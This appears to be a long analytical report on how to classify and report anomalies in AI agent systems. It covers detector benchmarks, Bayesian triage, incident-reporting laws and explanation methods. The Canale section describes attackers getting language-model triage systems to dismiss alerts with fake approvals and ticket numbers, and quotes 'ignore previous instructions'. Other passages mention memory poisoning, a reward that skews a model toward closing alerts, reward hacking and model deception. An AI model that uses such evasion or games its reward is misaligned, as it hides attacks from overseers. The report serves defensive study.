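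Each test set contained 200 logs, half of them anomalous, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. The table shows the combined detector's results in the main experiment, which covered five of the applications.

| Anomaly | Class | Accuracy | Share of anomalies caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | System fault | 0.765 | 0.646 | 0.116 |
| Bias | System fault | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.326 |
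| Direct injection, false information | Attack | 0.823 | 0.884 | 0.238 |
| Direct injection, wasted computing | Attack | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.238 |
| Direct injection, planted instruction | Attack | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.238 |
| Indirect injection | Attack | 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.060 |
| Memory poisoning | Attack | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.654 |
| **Average** | | **0.750** | **0.768** | **0.267** |

The averages count direct injection three times. If it counts only once, accuracy falls to 0.730 and the false positive rate rises to 0.279.

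The easiest and hardest anomalies to detect were both attacks. The indirect injection was the easiest because it made agents follow links in circles, so they took longer and made more calls. Memory poisoning was the hardest. It mostly changes what agents write, and the combined detector did slightly worse than guessing on it. The detector that used only text reached 0.715, so adding performance data made detection worse. A high anomaly score therefore indicates that a run was unusual in length or wording, but it is very little evidence of whether anyone intended it.

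A false positive rate of 0.267 would also be hard to manage in practice. If one run in 100 were anomalous, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct.

To reduce false alarms, LumiMAS passes each flagged log to a language model, which assigns one of six labels: benign, bias, hallucination, direct injection, indirect injection or memory poisoning. This cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. The model correctly labelled 95% of the benign logs and 78% of the bias cases. But it mislabelled most of the hallucinations, indirect injections and memory poisonings, and tended to label attacks as hallucinations.

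Solomon and colleagues suggest that a successful attack can be mistaken for a hallucination because both make the agent's output stray from its task. This is the more dangerous confusion for an operator, who would respond as if to a fault while the attacker remains free to try again. The retailer might spend a week improving its prompts when it should be blocking an account.

Letting the model invent its own labels did not solve the problem. The model described similar bias cases as "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" in one log and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly" in another.

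LumiMAS has no label for a policy violation or a business event, and it can mistake a legitimate change for an anomaly. In one experiment, giving the trip-planning agents a new weather tool raised the false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.89, while rewording an agent's description raised it only to 0.27. Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, so the main difficulty is knowing whether someone authorised the change. TraceAegis, which learns the usual order of tool calls, can also mistake a legitimate change for an anomaly.

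### Do the results hold for newer models?

The agents in the LumiMAS tests ran on GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, which are old models as of late 2026. Switching from GPT-4o mini to o3-mini lowered the combined detector's accuracy on hallucinations from 0.765 to 0.605 and raised its accuracy on memory poisoning from 0.477 to 0.730.

There appears to be no direct replication with current models. The closest study is *MAADBench*, in which Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents running on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The agents solved puzzles modelled on an escape room. The researchers generated each puzzle with its solution, so they could automatically label every action as right or wrong.

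Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector learned from | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| No training on these traces | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only, as in LumiMAS | 0.70 |
| Normal actions, with labels on 5% of the anomalies | 0.80 |
| Fully labelled actions | 0.88 |

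Labelled examples helped a great deal, but few operators have them. Errors in long-term planning were the hardest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.51. Detectors were also more likely to miss a mistake that led to others than a similar one that occurred alone. An alarm may therefore lead an investigator to a later error instead of the original one.

MAADBench contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether newer systems would still confuse attacks with hallucinations. It does suggest that anomalies in better agents are still not easy to detect.

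### Combining weak clues

When no single clue identifies the class, an operator can still estimate how likely each class is. Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability for each class, which is its probability before the new evidence. The operator multiplies this by the likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that class were the true one, and divides by the total for all the classes:

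P(class given evidence) = P(class) × P(evidence given class) / Σ [P(class) × P(evidence given class)].

Suppose the retailer thinks, from past experience, that 5% of its refund surges are attacks, 25% are system faults, 10% are policy violations and 60% are business events (these numbers are invented). An analyst finds that most of Tuesday's refunds went to new accounts. This would be common in an attack by people who open accounts to exploit a trick, but rare in a fault that repeats payments to ordinary customers. The analyst then checks the calendar and finds no sale.

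| Class | Prior | Likelihood of new accounts | Probability after this clue | Likelihood of no sale | Probability after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5% | 0.60 | 32% | 0.90 | 46% |
| System fault | 25% | 0.05 | 14% | 0.90 | 19% |
| Policy violation | 10% | 0.20 | 22% | 0.90 | 30% |
| Business event | 60% | 0.05 | 32% | 0.10 | 5% |

For an attack, the first step is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The same multiplication gives 0.0125 for a fault, 0.02 for a violation and 0.03 for a business event. The four results add up to 0.0925, so the probability of an attack is 0.03 / 0.0925, or about 32%. Repeating the process with the second clue, the empty calendar, raises the probability of an attack to about 46%. The empty calendar makes a business event much less likely, which raises the probability of every other class, even though it is no more typical of an attack than of a fault.

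An attack is now the most likely explanation, although it is still slightly more likely that the cause is something else.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If only 1% of past surges were attacks and 64% were business events, the probability of an attack given the same two clues would be 14%. Many retailers would struggle to tell whether their own rate of attacks is 1% or 5%, because they have seen few confirmed attacks and may have recorded some attacks as faults.

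Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the clues are independent within each class, which they may not be. A popular video about a kettle could bring in new customers without any sale in the calendar, so one event would explain both clues. If the two clues occurred together in 4% of business events, instead of the 0.5% that the multiplication implies, the probability of an attack would be 34%.

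### When should the retailer stop the agent?

The retailer does not have to be sure of the class before it acts. Suppose that halting the agent for the afternoon costs £10,000 in staff time and lost custom, while an unchecked attack would cost £50,000. If p is the probability of an attack, halting is worthwhile when

p × £50,000 > £10,000,

which means when p is above 20%. Before the analyst looked at the accounts, the expected loss from an attack was £2,500, so it made sense to let the agent run. After the first clue it was about £16,000, and after both it was nearly £23,000. The retailer should halt the agent even though an attack is less likely than not.

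This simple rule leaves out the losses that a halt would prevent if the cause were a fault, such as repeated payments. Including them would lower the threshold. The rule also covers only two options. Suppose the retailer could instead hold refunds to new accounts, at a cost of £1,000, and that this would prevent 80% of the loss from an attack. If the probability of an attack were 46%, the expected cost of holding these refunds would be about £5,600, compared with £10,000 for a full halt. A full halt would be better only if that probability were above 90%.

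### More than one class at once

The probabilities in the table add up to 100% because the calculation assumes that exactly one class is present. Evidence for one class therefore counts as evidence against the others, which can be dangerous.

Suppose the analyst had found a sale in the calendar. With likelihoods of 0.1 for each of the first three classes and 0.9 for a business event, the probability of an attack would fall to about 9%, and the retailer would let the agent run. The sale would explain the extra refunds, but it wouldn't show that all of them are legitimate, because a fraudster may have waited for it.

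Estimating the probability of each class separately is safer. The retailer might be 95% sure that a sale is under way and still think there is a 30% chance of an attack. It could then keep serving customers while checking the suspicious refunds. Separate estimates also work when an attack succeeds because of a fault.

The real cause may also fall outside the four classes as the retailer understands them. Giving an "unexplained" category its own probability would stop the calculation from assigning all the weight to causes someone has already thought of.

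### Triage by language models

Large organisations have too many alerts for people to investigate them all. Some use language models for triage, which means deciding which alerts a person needs to see. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated technology company based on what Google has published about its systems. The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day and included 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them.

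In one experiment, detectors found 39 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Two Gemini models then reviewed the alerts and closed those they classified as harmless. False alarms fell by about 90%, to around three a day. However, the models also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31% to 44%), so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

Direct orders to the model, such as "ignore previous instructions", rarely helped an attacker, while believable excuses worked better. In one test, an automated attacker could revise its text after each failure. It disguised malicious programs as urgent repairs that engineers had approved, or put a ticket number in the justification field. Within eight attempts, it got the smaller model to close 56% of the attacks that the model had previously passed to an analyst. The excuses imitated the evidence that would make an action legitimate,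 so a triage system has to check for itself whether the action was approved.

Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close any other alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts, and the newer model, Gemini 4, dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, the model dismissed four of the 23 attacks that the rules left to it. The detectors were the larger weakness, since the whole system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.

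The rewards used in training can teach a triage model to weigh its errors wrongly. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to a person. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for closing it and 0.5 for sending it on. If the probability of an attack is p, closing an alert earns (1 − p) − p on average, while sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4.

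That threshold would be very bad for the retailer. If a person can check an alert for £20 and a missed attack costs £50,000, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.04%. In Canale's tests, this training increased the share of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack that the model wrongly closed from 36% to between 43% and 86%, depending on the training run. Canale thinks the reward may explain the increase but could not test this directly, because the model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

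### Evidence that separates the classes

Evidence from outside the detector is often more useful than better statistics on the same data, since a drift test may give the same result for a product recall and a fraud.

| Evidence | What it can separate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the instructions | A customer's hostile text from a supervisor's edit or the agent's own choice | The log may omit the document or web page that the agent read |
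| Identity | Authorised staff and real buyers from impostors | A thief may use a genuine account |
| Replay | The cause of a failure from something that merely happened at the same time | It shows that a text had an effect, but not why someone wrote it |
| Change records | An approved update from a change that nobody can explain | An approved update may contain a fault |

Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much some of this evidence matters in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They made one of nine components in an agent system choose a valid but wrong reference, as if the refund agent had noted the wrong order number. Several steps later, the system updated the wrong record. Five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the logs and tried to find the original mistake.

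With complete logs, the models found the faulty step in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the logs to the basic fields that OpenTelemetry, a common monitoring standard, can carry. The models still detected almost every failure, but they found its origin at most 0.5% of the time and nearly always chose the visible symptom instead.

Every model's success rate fell to zero when the logs omitted only the content of the decisions, such as which reference a component chose. The models succeeded in 6% to 62% of cases when the logs contained the decisions, the sources behind them and the result of the final check. Adding which component had acted raised this to between 86% and 100%. The models did much worse on 218 traces of real failures from a public collection, identifying the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases even with full logs.

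Sometimes the evidence cannot distinguish the classes. Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures with different origins but identical logs, so the only correct answer was that there was not enough evidence. When the logs were sparse, no model named a single origin. When the logs were more detailed, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. The extra detail could not identify the cause, but it apparently made a confident answer easier to produce. Prompting the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate of single-origin answers to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but did not help DeepSeek or Qwen.

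These experiments are about locating faults and do not include attacks. An investigator needs at least as much information to tell a fault from an attack, because a bug or a hostile instruction could cause the same wrong choice.

Replay can then test a suspected cause, just as it can locate an agent's faulty step. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes one such method, DoVer. The retailer could rerun Tuesday's requests in a test system with a payments service that responds promptly. If refunds fall from 600 to 200, the slow payments service was the cause. If they stay at 600, the retailer could remove the text in the "reason for return" box and rerun the requests. If refunds then fall, the text made the agent skip its check. The retailer would still need to find out who wrote the text, and how many accounts used it, before calling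 the event an attack.

### The technology outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages led many people to suspect an attack. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the known causes.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun to install in the summer |
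| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the country, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | US National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance |

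United Airlines and Marriott also had problems, and Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic-buying. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, though they came so close together that a common cause seemed plausible. The companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

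Change records were probably the most useful evidence, because several of the failures followed a specific update or repair. Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, points out in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that routine work on live systems was enough to disrupt email, payroll, banking and air travel. Large organisations do this work constantly, so some outages will fall in the same week by chance.

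These explanations come from the organisations themselves, which have the best records but also reasons to avoid admitting to a successful attack. A report of "no evidence" is more reassuring when the investigation was thorough. Finding no signs of an attack cuts the odds of one to a tenth of what they were if the investigation would find signs of a real attack nine times out of ten, but only halves them if it would find signs half the time.

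The threat of attack did play an indirect part in at least one outage. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations were hurrying to repair them before criminals could use them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart as expected after these repairs, and that this is what happened at the NSA. The immediate cause was therefore a fault during authorised work.

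There was also a real attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system used to analyse public information. The innocent explanations for the other failures did not apply to this breach, which needed its own investigation.

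## Which anomalies threaten security, privacy or safety, and which mainly concern governance?

An anomaly's class describes its cause, which is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A bug can expose as many customer records as an attacker, while a successful attack may only make a chatbot swear at its user. The possible harms fall under security, privacy, safety and governance.

Security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) uses definitions of these terms from ISO, the international standards body. Information is confidential if unauthorised people and processes cannot get it, has integrity if it is accurate and complete, and is available if authorised users can get it on demand. Privacy concerns the improper exposure or use of personal data. Safety concerns harm to people, property or critical services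 such as hospitals and power grids. Governance covers accountability, compliance, oversight and cost control.

A leak of customers' addresses harms both security and privacy, but some anomalies harm only one. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, breaches security but may obtain no personal data. A retailer that uses order histories for a purpose the law does not allow violates its customers' privacy even if its systems are secure.

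Each class can affect each concern.

| Class | Security | Privacy | Safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A rival copies a model through thousands of accounts | Hidden text makes an agent email a customer's order history to a stranger | Poisoned training data makes a medical assistant recommend a dangerous dose | Someone floods an agent with long tasks and uses up a month's computing budget in a day |
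| System fault | Endless retries overload the payments service | A failed match between tables puts one customer's address in another's email | A unit error turns a dose of 5 milligrams into 5 grams | The log omits approvals, so nobody can show who allowed a payment |
| Policy violation | An administrator shares a password | Staff paste customers' complaints into a banned chatbot | A manager switches off human review of a hospital's triage tool to save time | An agent splits a £12,000 purchase into three orders that need no approval |
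| Unexpected business event | A rush of genuine customers makes the service unavailable | After a merger, an agent shows staff the records of customers they have no reason to see | A new disease changes which symptoms are dangerous, and a triage model sends sick people home | A product recall uses up the refund budget |

Some of these examples involve a second class. The merger is legitimate, for instance, but the access settings that nobody updated are a fault.

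The table shows which effects are possible, not how often they occur. Policy violations and business events probably have more of their effects in the last column, since a missed approval or an overspent budget often hurts nobody outside the organisation. If the office needed all twelve laptops and paid a fair price, the split purchase is a matter for a manager. But a governance problem can make a later problem worse. Without approval records, the retailer would struggle to tell which of its £900 refunds were fraudulent.

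Some supervisors already examine these concerns separately. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework has separate components for governance and accountability, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity, operational resilience and performance monitoring, so a problem with one credit model could lead to findings under several components.

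### Cause guides the investigation, consequence sets the urgency

An investigator who knows the class knows which records to check first. How quickly anyone has to check them depends mainly on the harm.

Suppose the retailer gets two alerts on the same morning. A stranger has given the refund agent a hostile instruction, which it refused. A bug has also put another customer's name and address in every refund confirmation since eight o'clock. A team that always deals with attacks first would start with the failed attack. If the agent sends 50 confirmations an hour, each hour of delay in fixing the bug would expose the details of up to 50 more people.

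A legitimate business event can be just as urgent. Suppose a lender's model approves a group of applicants of whom 4% usually fail to repay, and a sharp rise in interest rates then increases that share to 12%. This change is an example of concept drift. Nobody has attacked the model, its code works as before and the staff have followed every rule, yet for every 1,000 loans it approves, about 80 more borrowers take on debts they cannot repay. Even if an engineer correctly classifies the alert as a business event, the lender still has to stop or correct the model.

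The same can happen in medicine. If a new disease makes a mild cough more dangerous, a triage model may send home patients who need treatment, even though it identifies their symptoms as accurately as before. Confirming that an event is legitimate should therefore never be enough to close an alert.

Urgency depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is still happening and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, the retailer can often recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger.

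An anomaly's class has some effect on urgency because it helps predict what will happen next. A bug that affects customers in one region will often stay there, whereas an attacker who has obtained ten records may come back for the rest. If the retailer learns that a supposed fault was an attack, it should treat the case as more urgent even if the harm so far is the same. Its first alert could read "Personal data exposed, still continuing, cause unknown", and an analyst can fill in the cause later.

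### AI as the object or the subject of an incident

NIST's two proposed categories, which Raunak and Cihon presented at a workshop on 14 May 2026, depend on AI's role in an incident.

AI is the object of an incident when someone attacks it. The working definition covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. It also covers other systems that the AI enables or creates, and information stored on any of these systems. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, membership inference and attacks on suppliers or cloud infrastructure.

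Under the working definition, AI is the subject of an incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Misuse includes a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, or a government running cyberattacks through several accounts with an AI provider. Malfunctions include hallucinations, reward hacking, failures in critical infrastructure, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) that encourages delusions or self-harm.

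One event can fit both categories. If a hostile message makes the refund agent send someone's order history to a stranger, the agent is both the target of the attack and the immediate source of the harm. Copying a model can also fit both. Raunak and Cihon list model theft under the first category and an attacker using distillation to train an uncensored version of a model under the second.

An accidental leak of customer records is harder to classify. Raunak and Cihon summarise the first category as "adversarial compromise" and the second as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". On a strict reading, the leak fits neither summary, because it was caused by a bug rather than an adversary and it compromises confidentiality, which is a security property. The working definition of the second category would include it, because a malfunction caused harm. NIST could cover such leaks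 by using that definition and dropping the exclusion.

This scheme has no separate category for legitimate business events. The kettle recall is not an incident, because nobody attacked the agent and the agent harmed nobody. The lender's model after the rise in interest rates would fit the second category, since the "use" of an AI system can cause harm without a malfunction. A surge of genuine customers that makes an AI service unavailable would count as an incident only if the loss of service caused harm. This makes sense for a body that sets priorities for national incident response, but a company that used the two categories for everyday alerts would have nowhere to record the recall and might investigate it again the next time.

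NIST also planned its work around this division. One workstream was to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other was to recommend responses to misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. An accidental leak of a few thousand shoppers' addresses would probably not be a priority for either.

In November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice summarising it, lists several areas for future work:

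- updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, including the guide by Nelson and colleagues
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

The last item would matter to the retailer immediately. If the refund agent leaks an address before anyone has settled who must share evidence, the retailer may have to negotiate with the model's developer during the emergency.

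The notice describes harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Adding "unintended actions" to the May categories is useful because the term can include control incidents. The notice does not mention legitimate changes in a system's surroundings.

### Which incidents must a company report?

The main laws define a reportable incident largely by its consequences. Four of them have quite different triggers and deadlines.

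| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Latest deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies, but most of the high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | In force |
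| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not require an attacker or a broken component.

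The 15 days are an upper limit. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it appears to cover few systems so far, if any. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore run an old credit model for years without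 having to report its failures under Article 73.

Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, about the breach. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

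The GDPR affects far more companies because almost every business holds personal data. Its definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure as well as theft. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell those people without undue delay. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave these duties in place, so one event can require a report under both laws.

The American laws apply only to frontier models, which are the models trained with the most computing power. California and New York use very similar definitions of a critical safety incident. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists four kinds in the New York law:

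- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Someone could steal a model's weights and sell them without causing a reportable incident if nobody was hurt and no catastrophic harm followed. Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report before anyone is harmed.

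Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's and gave New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72-hour deadline is the one Hochul announced at the first signing, as CIO Dive reported. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

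None of the four laws would normally require the company to report a problem that concerns only governance, such as the split laptop purchase or the overspent refund budget. It has to find and correct such problems itself, perhaps through an internal audit.

### One leak under two stories

Suppose the refund agent emails the names, addresses and order histories of 3,000 European customers to people who should not have them, and the retailer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The cause could be an attack, in which a message that looked like a complaint contained instructions to export the records, or a fault, in which an update broke the match between customers and orders, so the agent attached other people's histories to its replies.

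| Scheme | Attack story | Fault story |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Report by nine o'clock on Thursday | Report by nine o'clock on Thursday |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report, since a refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk | No report, for the same reason |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No report, since the retailer does not develop frontier models and nobody is hurt | No report, for the same reasons |
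| NIST's proposed categories | AI under attack | A malfunction under the working definition, but neither category under the strict summaries |

The class makes no difference to the retailer's legal duty to report. The two stories differ only under NIST's categories, which are voluntary. The retailer might not know the class by Thursday, but the GDPR allows it to send information in stages, so it can report the disclosure first and explain the cause later.

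The class affects what the report contains and how the retailer responds. If the cause was an attack, the retailer should call the police, block the account and look for similar messages. If it was a fault, the retailer should undo the update and identify everyone who received the wrong history. If the agent had exported the records without any instruction or bug, the case could also be a control incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators report to the government.

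The number of records alone would not justify a report. If 3,000 customers asked for copies of their own data after a news story about the retailer, and the agent sent each of them the right file, the same volume of data would go out, but there would be no breach.

Suppose the same leak comes from a lender's new credit-scoring system in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The lender developed the system itself, so it is the provider and would have to consider whether the leak breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach could make the leak a serious incident in either scenario. The lender would still have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and under the AI Act within 15 days at most.

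Here the class of anomaly would affect what the lender may do before it reports. The EU AI Act forbids a provider to investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it has first informed the authorities. In the attack scenario, the lender can block an account without altering the model. In the fault scenario, its engineers would normally repair one part and see whether the problem disappears, which the rule restricts. They could instead preserve the original system and test the repair on a copy.

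### Should AI security incidents have their own reports?

Bieringer and colleagues argue for a separate scheme for AI security incidents because investigating an attack requires different information from investigating an ordinary failure. They interviewed twelve industry experts, compared the experts' requests with existing databases and drafted a form with more than 25 questions. The form covers the model and its suppliers, the attacker's access and intent, the defences in place, the resulting harm and whether the same attack could work on other systems.

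Bieringer and colleagues doubt that existing schemes could collect this information. The CVE programme, a public catalogue of software flaws, works well for ordinary programs, which many companies share. AI companies often keep their models secret, and many weaknesses of AI models are already well known, so it is more useful to learn how somebody exploited a weakness than to catalogue it. General databases of AI incidents mix attacks with unethical uses and other failures. In mid-2024, they knew of only one collection focused on AI security, with 32 incidents.

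The draft scheme defines an AI security incident as an event that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of rights. An accidental leak could meet this definition, which shows how hard it is to separate attacks from accidents. The scheme uses the attacker's intent to check that each report belongs in it, but investigators often learn intent last. It also does not cover AI agents, which is a serious limitation now that so many incidents involve them.

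When three of the authors tested the draft on incidents from existing databases, their answers mostly agreed. They disagreed more about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. A retailer's staff would probably find questions about the type of harm at least as difficult.

The best argument for a single reporting channel is that companies have to report incidents before they know the cause. Bieringer and colleagues recognise that existing AI incident schemes could be extended to security, although they prefer a separate one. With separate channels, if the retailer mistook an attack for a hallucination, as language models did in the LumiMAS tests, it would send the report to the people who study malfunctions, and those who look for attackers might never see it. It would also be harder to notice that ten "faults" at ten companies began with the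 same hostile message.

A single reporting channel could also save work. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked companies for examples of how reporting under the AI Act interacts with other reporting regimes. The Act already prevents some duplication, for example by limiting Article 73 reports on AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Some providers will report only to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office that administers New York's RAISE Act will be able to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

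But companies may want to put less in a report if more people will read it, since a detailed account of an attack could help other attackers or reveal trade secrets. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. State officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. A shared channel would need similar protection, with technical details available only to those who need them.

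The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against reporting deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. The Forum is an association of AI developers, who would benefit from longer deadlines, but the concern is reasonable because a company that has to name a cause within three days may guess. The Forum also warns governments not to assume that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond. For example, a regulator cannot stop the agent from sending emails, even with a perfect report of the leak.

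A single channel with reports in two stages would be most practical. The first report would briefly state what happened, who is affected, whether the harm is continuing and what the company has done about it. The company could list the cause as "unknown". The authority could then ask for Bieringer and colleagues' security details if it suspected an attack, or for test results and change records if it suspected a fault. If the retailer first reported a broken update and a week later found a hostile message in the trace, it would correct its original report, and the security specialists would receive the case without a second notification.

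## What should the explanation of an anomaly contain?

An explanation may have to cover why the detector raised an alarm, what caused the event, and who is accountable for it. For the retailer's Tuesday, "600 refunds is 16 standard deviations above the mean" fully explains the alarm. But it doesn't show that a slow payments service made the agent pay every customer three times, or whether the payments supplier or the retailer's own engineers should be held accountable.

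*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) illustrates the gap between the first two questions with credit cards. A bank wants to catch fraud, but its detector flags something narrower, such as unusually large payments or payments from a new place. Separate software that explains the alarm may then report that the payment happened at midnight. Even if that is true, the time may not be why the detector flagged the payment, and it does not show that anyone stole a card.

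Knowing the cause does not establish who is responsible either. If the payments supplier's contract promised confirmation within five seconds, the supplier may be responsible for the repeated refunds. If the retailer's engineers knew that confirmations could arrive late and still let the agent retry without checking, they share the responsibility. An investigator needs the contract and the record of who approved the design, and neither is in the agent's trace. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, which can list the responsible parties. A company could keep a similar register that names an owner for each tool.

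### Two explanations of one alarm

Some detectors, such as LumiMAS, flag whatever they reconstruct badly. The simplest explanation of such an alarm is the reconstruction error of each feature, which is the squared difference between its actual and reconstructed values.

Suppose the retailer's detector uses three features of each afternoon: the number of refunds, the number of customers who receive one, and the average time the payments service takes to confirm a payment. It measures each in standard deviations from the usual level. On Tuesday, 200 customers, the usual number (0), receive 600 refunds (+16). Confirmations take 11 seconds on average (+6), when the usual average is 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

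The detector has learned that refunds and customers rise and fall together, so it reconstructs both as their average, (16 + 0) / 2 = 8. It always reconstructs the confirmation time as normal.

| Feature | Actual | Reconstructed | Squared error | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 16 | 8 | 64 | 39% |
| Customers | 0 | 8 | 64 | 39% |
| Confirmation time | 6 | 0 | 36 | 22% |
| **Total** | | | **164** | |

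The detector raises an alarm at a threshold of 50, but the shares are a poor guide to the cause. The number of customers was exactly normal, yet its error is as large as that of the number of refunds. The confirmation time has the smallest error, although the slow payments service caused the whole problem.

Feature attribution divides the same score in another way. SHAP, a widely used method, replaces features with reference values in different combinations and averages the effect of each feature on the score. The results add up to the score:

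f(x) = φ₀ + φ(refunds) + φ(customers) + φ(time).

φ₀ is the score of the reference case, and every other φ is one feature's contribution. For this detector, f(x) = (refunds − customers)² / 2 + time². If the reference is an ordinary afternoon, refunds contribute 128, confirmation time contributes 36 and customers contribute nothing. These contributions seem more sensible than the reconstruction errors.

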